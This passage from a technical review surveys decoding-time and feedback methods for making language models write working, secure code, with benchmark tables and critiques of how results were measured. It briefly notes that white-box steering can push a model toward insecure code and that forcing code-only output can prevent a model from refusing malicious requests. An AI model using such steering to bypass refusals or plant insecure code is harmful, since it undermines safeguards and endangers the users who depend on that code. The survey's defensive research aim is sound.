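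They tested six models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks, sampling 100 programs per task. The table gives the averages over the six models. The last column shows how much longer each method took than the unchanged model to generate 20 tokens.

| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 86% | 62% | – |
| CoSec | 81% | 62% | 108% |
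| SCoDE (contrastive decoding) | 77% | 65% | 16% |
| SVEN | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepGuard | 78% | 70% | 8% |
| SafeCoder | 82% | 72% | about 0% |
| Task vectors | 89% | 79% | about 1% |

Only the task vectors raised the average share of working programs. They also had the highest share of programs that were both working and secure on five of the six models. Training them took 0.7 to 1.8 GPU-hours, about a tenth of SafeCoder's training time.

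The lead may be smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 by comparing results on the same 17 tasks, which favours their method. Taking 100 samples per task doesn't make up for having so few tasks, and they measured security only with CodeQL.

A second test, which avoids the first problem, used 12 tasks with four CWE types that weren't in the training data. The task vectors raised every model's functional-and-secure rate, by 2.0 to 39.1 percentage points. SafeCoder did much better than the task vectors on the two StarCoder2 models, but its training data included three of the four types.

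### Can better odds replace a guarantee?

Steering, contrastive decoding and task vectors cannot guarantee secure code, because the model can still choose an insecure token. Livshits argues that this is a serious weakness because attackers look for rare failures and need to find only one. Relying on hard rules alone is also risky, since the TypeScript results show that a strict rule can lose more working programs than it saves. A hard rule also guarantees only what it states, so an empty function can satisfy a rule against dangerous calls. The combined results from Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that a developer can use both approaches, with soft steering to make mistakes rarer and hard rules for the few cases that a checker handles well.

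Another drawback of constrained decoding is that the model gets no information about why a token was unavailable. *Generative Compilation* (2026) argues that silently removing a token can only affect what comes next, even when the real mistake is many lines earlier. This often happens in Rust, which has strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of data. Passing the compiler's error message to the model would let it fix the earlier line, but the software then has to interrupt generation and go back.

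All of these methods need white-box access, which most customers of commercial models don't have. When Dai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, PromSec was the only one of their four methods they could apply. A provider could run the others for its customers, as OpenAI already does with constrained decoding for structured output. But the published tests mostly cover open-weight models with 34 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger models make fewer simple mistakes, so they may gain less from these methods. In the TOML experiment, the largest model gained far less than the smallest.

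The same access makes these methods open to abuse. Forcing a model to write only code can prevent it from refusing a malicious request, which is the problem CodeShield addresses. Anyone who can steer a model towards secure code can also steer it towards insecure code, and Wendlinger and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was easier to push towards insecure answers than secure ones.

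## Does running unfinished code make the finished program more accurate?

Running unfinished code can make the finished program more accurate, at least on short programming exercises. In a 2025 experiment, an open-weight model solved 82.8% of one set of tasks by itself and 96.6% when software ran its possible next lines and gave it the results. The gain fell from 13.8 percentage points to 8.2 under more demanding tests, and some of it comes from trying repeatedly until a program passes.

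Studies of this approach measure whether programs work, not whether they are secure. An ordinary run of the surname lookup looks the same with or without the SQL injection weakness. (Using execution to find weaknesses means attacking the program, which these methods don't do.)

### Repairing a finished draft

Usually, software runs the code only after the model finishes a draft, then gives the model any errors or failed tests and asks for a revision. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested this with small models and found that the share of HumanEval tasks solved rose from 46.7% to 57.3% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 81.5% to 85.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. *PROBE* (2026) found that feedback raised pass@1 by an average of five percentage points across several programming languages. Rust gained the most, probably because so many first drafts in Rust failed to compile.

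Any check on a finished draft gives the model feedback late. Running partial code gives earlier feedback, but every run takes time, and some crashes occur only because the code is incomplete. The model can also get compiler messages early, as in *Generative Compilation*, but a program that compiles can still give wrong answers.

### EG-CFG: trying out the next lines

Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025), in *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, introduced EG-CFG, which runs several possible continuations before the model commits to a line. It repeats five steps for each line:

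1. The model writes three possible continuations of the program, each between two and eight lines long.
2. The software makes each continuation runnable. If Python can't parse it, the software adds `pass`, a statement that does nothing, to the last line. If that doesn't help, it deletes lines from the end until the code parses. It also removes duplicates.
3. It runs each continuation on the task's test cases and records an execution trace.
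4. It adds the continuations and their traces to the prompt.
5. It calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, with and without the traces, and blends the two sets.

The model writes the next line from the blended probabilities, using the same traces for every token in the line. Then the software starts again with new continuations.

One of the paper's examples is a function that finds the first character that appears only once in a piece of text. One continuation looks for a character with a count of 1 and, given "aabc", correctly returns "b". Another looks for a count of 2 and returns "a". The software doesn't label either continuation as right or wrong, so the model has to work that out from the traces.

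Write $P(t)$ for the probability of token $t$ without the traces and $Q(t)$ for its probability with them. The blended score $G(t)$ is:

$$\log G(t)=\log P(t)+\gamma\,[\log Q(t)-\log P(t)]$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. At 0 the traces have no effect, and at 1 the formula uses only the probabilities computed with the traces. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever the traces changed.

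Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 without the traces, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with them. With a strength of 2, each score is $Q(t)^2/P(t)$, which gives 0.8, 0.18 and 0.3. Dividing by their total of 1.28 gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The model would have picked B without the traces, and now picks A.

EG-CFG needs white-box access to the model. It also needs test cases, which Lavon and colleagues acknowledge are often missing in real projects.

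The table shows the share of tasks solved by DeepSeek-V3-0324, a large open-weight model from March 2025. MGDebugger, LPW and MapCoder mainly revise complete drafts. MBPP has 500 short Python tasks and HumanEval has 164. The versions marked ET keep the same tasks but add more demanding tests. CodeContests consists of competition problems.

| Method | MBPP | MBPP-ET | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | CodeContests |
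|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 82.8% | 64.8% | 82.92% | 79.20% | 41.81% |
| MGDebugger | 86.8% | 64.8% | 87.20% | 81.09% | – |
| LPW | 84.0% | 65.2% | 95.12% | 84.74% | – |
| MapCoder | 87.2% | 69.6% | 96.95% | 81.70% | 50.30% |
| EG-CFG | 96.6% | 73.0% | 96.95% | 87.19% | 58.18% |

EG-CFG matched or beat the other methods on every benchmark. It tied with MapCoder on HumanEval, but its programs did better on the extended tests.

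### Trying settings until a program passes

With EG-CFG, the model scored 96.6% on MBPP but 73.0% on MBPP-ET, so about 118 of the 500 programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. That drop alone doesn't count against EG-CFG, since the model's score without it also fell, from 82.8% to 64.8%. The gain from EG-CFG is a fairer measure, and on both MBPP and HumanEval it shrank from about 14 points to about 8 under the extended tests. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a much smaller model, the gain on MBPP shrank from 33.8 points to 17.2.

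The search over settings probably explains part of this. For each task, EG-CFG can try six temperatures, four continuation lengths, two prompts and four guidance strengths, or up to 192 combinations, and it returns the first program that passes the tests. The model alone gets one attempt, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The paper also doesn't describe keeping the tests that guide the model separate from those that score it. The MBPP score therefore measures how often at least one of many attempts passed tests that the software already had.

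With enough attempts, some wrong programs will pass weak tests by luck. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied this by using HumanEval's original tests to select programs and HumanEval+ to score them. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed HumanEval+, and even unlimited attempts could not remove this problem. This is consistent with the larger loss for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

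Tests can also reject correct programs, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns. Lavon and colleagues examined the 17 MBPP tasks that EG-CFG failed with the larger model. They found that nine had invalid tests and that EG-CFG's programs for those nine were correct. Some of the extended tests may be wrong too, so the 73.0% figure could be slightly too low.

Repeated attempts don't explain everything. Lavon and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model again:

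| Version | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.4% | 42.6% |
| EG-CFG with one continuation instead of three | 58.2% | 43.6% |
| EG-CFG with only the final values of variables | 76.4% | 51.2% |
| Full EG-CFG | 83.2% | 59.8% |

With one continuation, the method gained 8.8 points on the original tests but only 1.0 on the extended ones, roughly what you'd expect from trying many programs against known tests. However, full traces scored 8.6 points higher than final values on the extended tests. Both versions presumably searched the same settings, so the extra detail in the traces seems to have helped the model write better code.

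EG-CFG takes a lot of computation. With the larger model, it took an average of 271 seconds per MBPP task, compared with 284 for MapCoder, 842 for MGDebugger and 88 for LPW. The EG-CFG time is calculated as if all its settings ran in parallel, so it understates the total computation.

### ROCODE: going back when a check fails

EG-CFG looks ahead before it writes a line. *ROCODE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the model write the line and go back if there is an error.

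ROCODE checks the program after every statement. It uses a compiler to find problems such as invalid syntax and can run the code on test inputs to find crashes, endless loops and other runtime errors. It also checks for the same type of statement repeated too many times, a common way for small models to get stuck. Once the program is complete, ROCODE runs it on any public tests that include expected answers.

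When a check fails, ROCODE first returns to the place where the error appeared. If the same error comes back, or the error has no line number, the cause may be earlier. ROCODE then looks for the token at which the model was least certain, as measured by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$$

ROCODE goes back to the start of the statement that contains the token with the highest entropy. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while one between tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has about 0.08 bits.

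To avoid repeating the mistake, the software makes the failed path less likely without forbidding it. It multiplies the probability of each failed token by 0.9 to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of steps after the rollback point, and then rescales all the probabilities. Before rescaling, a failed token keeps 90% of its original probability one step after the rollback point and 35% ten steps after. This lowers the probability of the early tokens, which may have been fine, only slightly.

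The table shows the results for CodeLlama-7B at a temperature of 0. Jiang and colleagues gave the repair method the same token limit as ROCODE.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.1% | 24.4% | 35.5% | 29.3% |
| Repairing the finished draft | 31.3% | 24.5% | 35.7% | 29.4% |
| ROCODE | 53.8% | 45.5% | 40.5% | 32.3% |

ROCODE's gain on HumanEval fell only slightly under the extended tests, from 22.7 points to 21.1. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues used the examples in each task description for guidance and used the benchmark's unit tests only for scoring.

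ROCODE's gain was much smaller on MBPP, where it had one test input per task and no expected answer, so it could detect a crash but not a wrong result. Much of the gain on HumanEval therefore probably came from checking the finished program's answers and then going back, rather than from running unfinished code.

Another experiment also suggests that the choice of rollback point matters less than checking the code at all. With its best sampling settings, ROCODE solved 57.3% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 26.7% for the model alone. When it discarded the whole partial program and started again after each error, it still solved 50.6%, keeping more than three-quarters of the gain.

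The paper's headline figure of 23.8% is a relative gain over PG-TD, a method that uses test results to search for better programs. ROCODE scored 57.3% and PG-TD scored 46.3%, a difference of 11 percentage points. The repair method is a weak baseline because it gained almost nothing, while the even smaller Llama model in *Feedback Over Form* gained over 10 points from repair. ROCODE used 19% fewer tokens than repair but took about 25% longer, mostly because it kept calling the compiler.

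### SemGuard: judging a line without running it

Many mistakes don't cause an error that ROCODE could detect in a partial program. *SemGuard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 60% of the faulty programs from two small code models ran without an error but did the wrong thing. SemGuard therefore uses a second model that needs no tests and doesn't run the code, but is trained to judge whether the code so far is on course to solve the task.

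To train this evaluator, Wang and colleagues needed examples of the exact line where a program goes wrong. They paired correct and incorrect answers that the same programmer had written for a competition problem, and kept the pairs that were more than 90% similar. If the two programs differed in one line, that line was the mistake. If they differed in several, a larger language model picked the line that caused the fault. They then cut off both programs after that line and trained the evaluator to distinguish the correct fragment from the incorrect one.

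While the main model writes, the evaluator scores the program after each line, starting with the second. If the score is 0.5 or less, SemGuard deletes the line, multiplies the probability of its first token by 0.8, and lets the model try again. After three unsuccessful attempts, it keeps the line with the highest score. In one example, a line that created an empty list scored 0.38. The model replaced it with the start of a loop, which scored 0.76.

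The table shows pass@1 for four models on tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems that the evaluator had not trained on.

| Model | Model alone | ROCODE | SemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 7.68% | 9.06% | 10.04% |
| QwenCoder-7B | 8.62% | 9.21% | 10.87% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 6.74% | 7.80% | 8.74% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 5.56% | 8.73% | 8.28% |

SemGuard raised CodeLlama-7B's score from 5.56% to 8.28%, which the paper reports as a 48.92% relative improvement, but ROCODE did slightly better. On the paper's own test set, SemGuard raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 30.28% to 38.06%, compared with 35.83% for ROCODE. That set has only 120 problems, so SemGuard's lead over ROCODE is fewer than three problems.

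SemGuard is faster than ROCODE because it doesn't run the unfinished code. It took 13 seconds per task, compared with 32.5 for ROCODE and 6 for the model alone. But its accuracy depends heavily on the evaluator. With a 770-million-parameter evaluator instead of the usual 1.3 billion, DeepSeek-Coder scored 28.33%, worse than with no guidance.

A bad evaluator can make the model delete good code. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had a model try 100 times to complete each of a set of fragments that each method had rejected. If any completion passed the tests, they counted the rejection as a false alarm. Human reviewers judged the rest. SemGuard's false alarm rate was at most 40% on most tasks, while ROCODE's averaged over 50%.

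This measure is harsh on both methods, because if only one completion in 100 works, going back is probably the right decision, even though the fragment could have led to a correct program. Constrained decoding raises the same distinction between code that the model can complete correctly and code that it probably will.

SemGuard also has trouble with mistakes that involve several functions or files, which limits its use in real projects. A test, by contrast, can run all the parts together.

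### Tests that a model writes for itself

When a project has no suitable tests, the model can write its own. But it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test, or change a correct program to satisfy a wrong test.

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests for each task. On HumanEval, GPT-4o predicted the correct answer for 89.8% of its tests, but all ten answers were correct for only 59.1% of the tasks. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, got all ten right for 44.5% of the tasks.

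One wrong test is enough to reject a correct program. On LiveCodeBench's easy problems, tests written by GPT-4o rejected 65.4% of its own programs, and 87% of those rejected were correct. On the hard problems, most rejected programs were wrong, because GPT-4o rarely solved a hard problem.

The researchers then compared giving the model three kinds of feedback from these tests: just a verdict that its program was wrong, the details of a failed test, or an execution trace with no verdict or expected answer. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ tasks the model solved after one round of repair.

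| Model | No repair | Verdict | Failed test | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 87.2% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 88.4% | 81.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 82.3% |

Showing the models details of a failed test made every one of them less accurate, because the expected answer in those details was often wrong. Traces avoid this problem because the test's input is usually valid and the trace shows what the program did with it. But the gains from traces were only about one point, and Llama 3 still lost nearly four points.

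Traces weren't always the best feedback, either. On LiveCodeBench as a whole, a simple verdict raised GPT-4o's score by 3.3 points, compared with 1.3 points for a trace.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones write better tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75.2% of deliberately introduced bugs, Cursor's 64.7% and Codex's 54.6%, compared with 56.6% for tests by human programmers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that better models write fewer but more precise tests. However, catching bugs introduced into working code is different from predicting what a program should do before a correct version exists.

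Better tests may still not lead to more solved tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to fix real issues in Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and GPT-5.2 for only 2.4%, but they solved similar shares of all the issues (74.4% and 71.8%).

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of 500 issues, as many as before, and its output grew by 19.8%. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it read 49% fewer tokens and solved 304 issues instead of 317. With the same instruction, DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner solved 291 instead of 300. Neither drop in solved issues was statistically significant, but the results are consistent with a real loss of several percentage points for either model.

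Running code may still be useful, since agents that wrote no test files could run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines. The test files also contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five checks per issue. In effect, the agents were often making their own execution traces, which fits the finding that a trace can be safer feedback than the result of a self-written test.

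### Running generated code safely

Methods that run unfinished code execute much more code than the user sees. If EG-CFG tries three continuations for each line and runs each one on three tests, it can need 90 runs to write a ten-line function once, and it may repeat the process with many settings. Most of those runs execute code that won't be in the final program and that nobody will review.

This code should therefore run in a sandbox with no passwords or access keys and, for most programming exercises, no network connection. With a connection, a bad line could send data to a stranger or install a package whose name the model invented. If a task needs the internet, the sandbox can block all but specific addresses.

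Time limits are especially important for unfinished code. Suppose a model has written `while i < n:` but not the line that increases `i`. Adding `pass` to make the code runnable creates a loop that never ends. A loop that keeps adding items to a list can also use up the computer's memory before the model writes the condition that stops it. The sandbox therefore also needs to limit memory and disk space, and to stop every process the code has started, not just the first.

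Changes left by one continuation, such as a modified file, may also make the next behave differently, and its trace would then mislead the model. Starting each run in a fresh sandbox prevents this but adds a delay, which can become significant with dozens of runs per function.

### Running code while the model keeps writing

In EG-CFG, the model has to wait each time its unfinished code runs. *Executing as You Generate* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this wait rather than improve the code. Ordinary decoding never changes what is already written, so a complete statement can run while the model writes the next one. The paper's system, EAGER, does this for short Python scripts, such as those that chatbots write to analyse data.

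EAGER reads tokens as they arrive and passes each statement to a Python session once the statement is definitely complete. For example, it can't send a function until the next token shows that the function has ended. The session keeps all the variables from earlier statements. If several statements are waiting, EAGER runs them together.

Normally the user waits for the time it takes to write the program plus the time it takes to run it:

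$$T_{\text{normal}}=T_{\text{write}}+T_{\text{run}}$$

With EAGER, most of the running happens during the writing, so only the last part adds to the wait:

$$T_{\text{EAGER}}\approx T_{\text{write}}+T_{\text{last part}}$$

In tests that replayed finished programs at fixed speeds, EAGER hid an average of 89.8% of the running time. The total wait usually fell by much less, because writing the code takes longer than running it. On one set of data analysis tasks, the average wait with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 8.5 seconds to 7.9. The largest reduction for programs without errors was 37.3%, when a fast Gemini model wrote plotting code.

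Some statements shouldn't run early, because a script might delete a file before the model has finished writing the script. EAGER looks for the names of Python modules that change files, use the network, start processes or depend on the time. If it finds one, it waits for the complete program. This check could miss a library that isn't on its list. It also only affects when code runs, so Sun and colleagues rely on the sandbox to control what the code can do.

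Running code early can also help models fix errors. When a statement fails, EAGER can stop the model immediately and show it the error. Sun and colleagues compared this with letting the model finish the program before it saw the error. On three sets of data analysis and plotting tasks, all seven models fixed a larger share of errors when they were stopped early. The average increase was 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the set.

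The rest of a failed program may mislead the model, because it builds on a result that doesn't exist. On these tasks, the error typically came about a third of the way through the code. But on tasks that required a particular version of a software library, stopping early lowered the share of errors fixed by about four percentage points on average. On those tasks, the later code often contained clues about which version the model was writing for.

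An error counted as fixed if it didn't occur again, even if the program then gave a wrong answer. The results therefore show that early feedback can help a model get past a crash, but not how often it leads to a correct program.

EAGER would also be hard to combine with ROCODE or SemGuard, because it relies on the model never deleting a line. If the software deletes a statement that has already run, the statement's effects remain in the Python session, so the software would have to restore both the text and the session to an earlier state.

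## Can compilers and security scanners correct code while it is being written?

Compilers can help models correct code while they write it, and security scanners sometimes can. In a July 2026 test of seven models on difficult Rust tasks, 20.7% of programs still failed to compile when the models got the compiler's errors only after finishing a file, compared with 13.1% when they also got errors during writing. A November 2026 study of the same approach had mixed results with a security scanner. With one model, the share of Python programs that were both functional and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4% on one benchmark and fell from 38.9% to 28.6% on another.

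Both methods stop the model partway, add a message to the text it receives, and let it write again. They need only black-box access, so they work with commercial models. They also don't run the unfinished program, so they avoid the endless loops and stray side effects of the methods in the previous section.

### Making half a program compile

A compiler needs a complete program. If the code stops in the middle of a line, the compiler reports missing brackets and an unfinished expression, even though the model was about to complete them. Constrained decoding avoids this with a special checker for unfinished code, but someone has to write that checker, and the front end of the Rust compiler has about 600,000 lines. *Generative Compilation* describes a method that needs less new code. A program called a sealor, about 5,000 lines long, turns the unfinished code into a complete program, and the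 ordinary compiler checks the result.

The paper's example is a function that removes a header from a message. With simpler names, the code so far looks like this:

```rust
fn strip(note: &mut String) -> String {
    let head = &note[..8];
    note.drain(..8);
    let urgent = head.
```

Rust allows several parts of a program to read a value at the same time, or one part to change it, but not both. Here `head` refers to the first few characters of `note` without copying them, which Rust calls borrowing. The next line deletes those characters, which Rust would allow if the last line didn't use `head`.

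The error becomes certain only at the dot, because until then `head` could have been the start of a longer name, such as a function defined later in the file. A constrained decoder would have to block the dot and push the model towards a name like that, although the real mistake is two lines up.

The sealor produces this instead:

```rust
fn strip(note: &mut String) -> String {
    let head = &note[..8];
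    note.drain(..8);
    &head;
    placeholder()
}
```

The software replaces the unfinished line with a simple use of `head`, adds a placeholder for the text the function must return, and closes the bracket. The placeholder can stand for a value of any type, so it doesn't cause a type error itself. The compiler rejects this program because of the conflict over `note`. The software matches the error to the lines the model wrote, then sends the model its code and the error message. The model starts again and makes `head` a copy of the header, which fixes the error.

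The model keeps writing while the compiler checks its code, and each new check uses the newest version. If the compiler rejects a version, the software discards everything the model added after it.

### Missed errors and false errors

Two properties describe how reliable a sealor is. Write $L$ for the set of programs that compile, $c$ for the code so far, $w$ for a possible continuation, and $S(c)$ for the sealed program. The sealor is complete if, for every $c$:

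$$\text{some } w \text{ gives } cw\in L \;\Longrightarrow\; S(c)\in L$$

It is sound if, for every $c$:

$$S(c)\in L \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{some } w \text{ gives } cw\in L$$

A complete sealor ensures that the compiler never rejects partial code that the model could still finish correctly, and a sound one ensures that it never accepts partial code that can't be finished correctly. No general method can guarantee both for a language with rules as rich as Rust's.

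Constrained decoding needs soundness because it can't go back once a token has led to a dead end. Generative compilation can, so its designers prioritized completeness. If one check misses an error, a later check can still find it, but a false error makes the model throw away good code. The TypeScript checker that Biagiola and colleagues re-tested raised a false error when it blocked a call to a function that the program defined later.

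A compiler can reject unfinished code that later lines would make valid. For example, a loop may give away a value and replace it before the next pass. If the model has written only the first half of the loop, the compiler would report that the second pass uses a missing value. The sealor therefore ends the half-written loop with a command that stops the program, so there is no second pass to check. The software also holds back errors that later code could resolve, such as a call to an undefined function, until the file is finished.

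For a small formal version of Rust, the researchers proved that their method is complete and that it is sound at the end of each statement. The proof checker Lean verified both results. They give only informal arguments for the full language, so false errors remain possible there.

### Fewer compiler errors, slightly more working programs

The seven models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. One task was to translate C libraries into Rust. The researchers used 20 libraries from a benchmark of 100, leaving out those that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.8 could translate without feedback. The other task was to write 30 small command-line programs using libraries that had recently changed, so that the models' training data was out of date.

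Each model got up to 20 rounds of feedback for a translation and up to 15 for a command-line program. With generative compilation, up to 10 of those rounds could come before the file was finished. The table shows averages over the seven models, and its last row shows how much time feedback added.

| | No feedback | Feedback after completion | Feedback during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to compile, both tasks | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
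| Passes tests, translation | 24.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Passes tests, changed libraries | 28.3% | 69.3% | 73.6% |
| Extra time | – | 233 seconds | 135 seconds |

Most of the benefit comes from having compiler feedback at all. Giving it earlier removed more than a third of the remaining compilation failures, but across both tasks it raised the share of programs that passed their tests only from 59.5% to 63.0%, so many of the extra programs that compiled evidently still failed their tests.

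Two of the 14 combinations of model and task account for two-thirds of that 3.5-point gain. Kimi K2.7 Code's share of working programs rose from 39.9% to 53.9% on translation, and GLM 5.2's rose from 53.3% to 71.7% on the changed libraries. The share fell in three combinations. The largest drop was from 48.3% to 41.7%, for the small Qwen model on the changed libraries.

That model often couldn't use the early feedback. It needed more than 10 restarts on 40.9% of tasks, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Weaker models often wrote the same faulty code again. ROCODE avoids this by making the failed tokens less likely, which requires access to the token probabilities.

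Early feedback saved time because the models didn't finish files that could no longer compile. Most of the saving came from models that needed many rounds. On translation, the small Qwen model's average time fell from 879 seconds to 357, while the time for Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

To find out how early errors appear, the researchers replayed 961 faulty files through the checker. It detected errors a median of 3 lines after the location the compiler reported in the finished file, compared with 89 lines for a check at the end. The longest delays mostly involved a missing name that the rest of the file might still have defined. Early messages were also shorter, averaging 5.5 errors instead of 13.8, because the first mistake hadn't yet led to others.

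These tasks suit the method well because Rust's compiler is strict and the researchers deliberately chose problems where models often write code that doesn't compile. The gains would probably be smaller on easier tasks or in a more permissive language.

Code that compiles can still be insecure. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, but it accepts a database query built by joining strings. Catching that flaw while the model is writing requires a security scanner.

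### Scanning after every line

A compiler error must be fixed before the program will build, but a scanner's warning may be a false alarm. Lunghi and colleagues tested whether scanner warnings are still good enough to guide a model as it writes Python. In both of their methods, the scanner Semgrep checks the code after each new line, as long as Python can parse the code so far.

The first method, Comment, puts the warning in the program. The model is instructed to describe each block of code in a short comment before writing it. When Semgrep flags a line, the software finds the last of these comments above that line and deletes everything after it. It then adds another comment containing the quoted warning and a promise to avoid the problem, and the model continues from there.

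The second method, Steering, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the warning to the end of the user's message, with advice on how to fix the problem. GPT-5.2 wrote this advice before the experiment, once for each Semgrep rule. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the advice only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same warning comes back, the model starts the program over, because the cause may be an early choice such as an imported package. The software rolls back each program at most five times.

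### Older methods that repair a finished draft

Lunghi and colleagues compared Comment and Steering with three methods that run only after the program is complete. The simplest is Self-Refine, in which the model reviews and revises its own code without a scanner.

*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) describes Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), in which a model reads a report from the security scanner Bandit, suggests several fixes and tries each one until Bandit finds nothing wrong. On 470 programming requests from Stack Overflow, FDSP reduced the share of GPT-4's programs that Bandit flagged from 40.2% to 7.4%. When GPT-4 reviewed its own code without a scanner, Bandit still flagged 24.8%.

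The evidence for using a scanner is weaker when the programs are checked with CodeQL, which played no part in the repairs. CodeQL flagged 7.7% of the programs after FDSP and 8.7% after GPT-4's own review. Either CodeQL misses much of what Bandit finds, or Bandit's report mainly helped the model avoid Bandit's warnings. Alrashedy and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired programs worked and acknowledged that some fixes might have broken them.

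*PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) repairs code without showing the model the scanner's report. It represents the program as a graph of the order in which its parts can run, and a neural network changes the graph to remove weaknesses. The software then turns the changed graph back into code. A language model writes a prompt that could have produced the repaired code, and uses that prompt to write the next version. Within 20 rounds, this method with GPT-3.5 Turbo removed most of the weaknesses that Bandit had found in 100 programs.

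The evidence that PromSec's programs still worked was thin. Nazzal and Khreishah mainly measured how similar the graphs were before and after. They also ran 20 specially written programs on random inputs, and all 20 gave the same outputs as before.

This contrasts with the rebuilt PromSec described at the start, which broke nearly all of one model's RiskyPy programs. The published software doesn't include the trained neural network, so Lunghi and colleagues had to train their own, which may be weaker than the original. However, Dai and colleagues also found that PromSec often made programs less functional.

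### Three benchmarks, from favourable to hostile

Lunghi and colleagues chose their benchmarks to vary how well a scanner's warnings match real problems.

*RiskyPy* is the most favourable benchmark. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tasks that combine up to three of 12 risky activities, such as running system commands or reading XML files, without mentioning security. They kept a task only if a model with 3 billion parameters could write a working program for it and a scanner flagged GPT-4o-mini's program. This left 101 tasks from 298 combinations. Lunghi and colleagues used a version with 73 tasks.

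RiskyPy has no tests to run, so a language model judges whether each program works. Three experienced reviewers disagreed about this when they checked 30 programs; one rejected only 3 and another rejected 24. The model agreed with the reviewers' majority verdict on 26 of the 29 programs that had one.

Scanners rarely flag anything on SecEvalPlus, part of a benchmark that Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) built in *Toward Secure Code Generation*. The benchmark uses executable tests, with an average of about four functional tests and five security tests per task.

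BaxBench is the least favourable benchmark. It tests security by carrying out real attacks on a running web application. Lunghi and colleagues used its 84 single-file Python tasks, and on these the scanner's most frequent warning contradicts the instructions.

The table gives the functional-and-secure rate for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. The last two columns show each method's output tokens and running time on RiskyPy, as multiples of what the model used without guidance.

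| Method | RiskyPy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 31.4% | 38.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 31.2% | 37.7% | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 31.2% | 2.4% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| PromSec | 44.7% | 29.3% | 38.1% | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Comment | 45.7% | 34.3% | 38.9% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 34.8% | 28.6% | 1.7 | 9.6 |

On RiskyPy, Steering, FDSP and Self-Refine all produced statistically significant gains, and Steering used a small fraction of the tokens the other two did. Self-Refine uses no scanner but came within a percentage point of Steering, so the improvement may come largely from having the model review its own code. With Steering, the share of programs judged safe rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%.

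Comment gave the model warnings from the same scanner and didn't help on RiskyPy. Semgrep still flagged 72.6% of the finished programs, compared with 31.1% after Steering. The model often didn't act on the comments, possibly because Comment leaves out GPT-5.2's advice on how to fix each problem. If so, part of Steering's gain comes from that advice and not from the scanner. Giving the model the same advice at the start, with no scanner, would test this, but the study didn't include that comparison.

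Steering uses few extra tokens but can be slow. DeepSeek wrote an average RiskyPy program in 2 seconds without guidance. Running Semgrep after every line and restarting the model raised this to about 19 seconds, slightly longer than FDSP took. On the slower Qwen2.5-72B, the scanner accounted for a much smaller share of the time, and steering took 1.7 times as long as unguided generation, compared with 7.9 times for FDSP and 20.2 times for PromSec.

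None of the five methods significantly improved the functional-and-secure rate of either Qwen2.5 model on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering lowered it from 31.5% to 28.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 34.7% to 30.6% for the 72-billion-parameter one, though both drops could be due to chance.

### Weaknesses that no rule matches

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so more than 94% of these programs would have stayed insecure even if the model had used the warnings to fix every flagged one.

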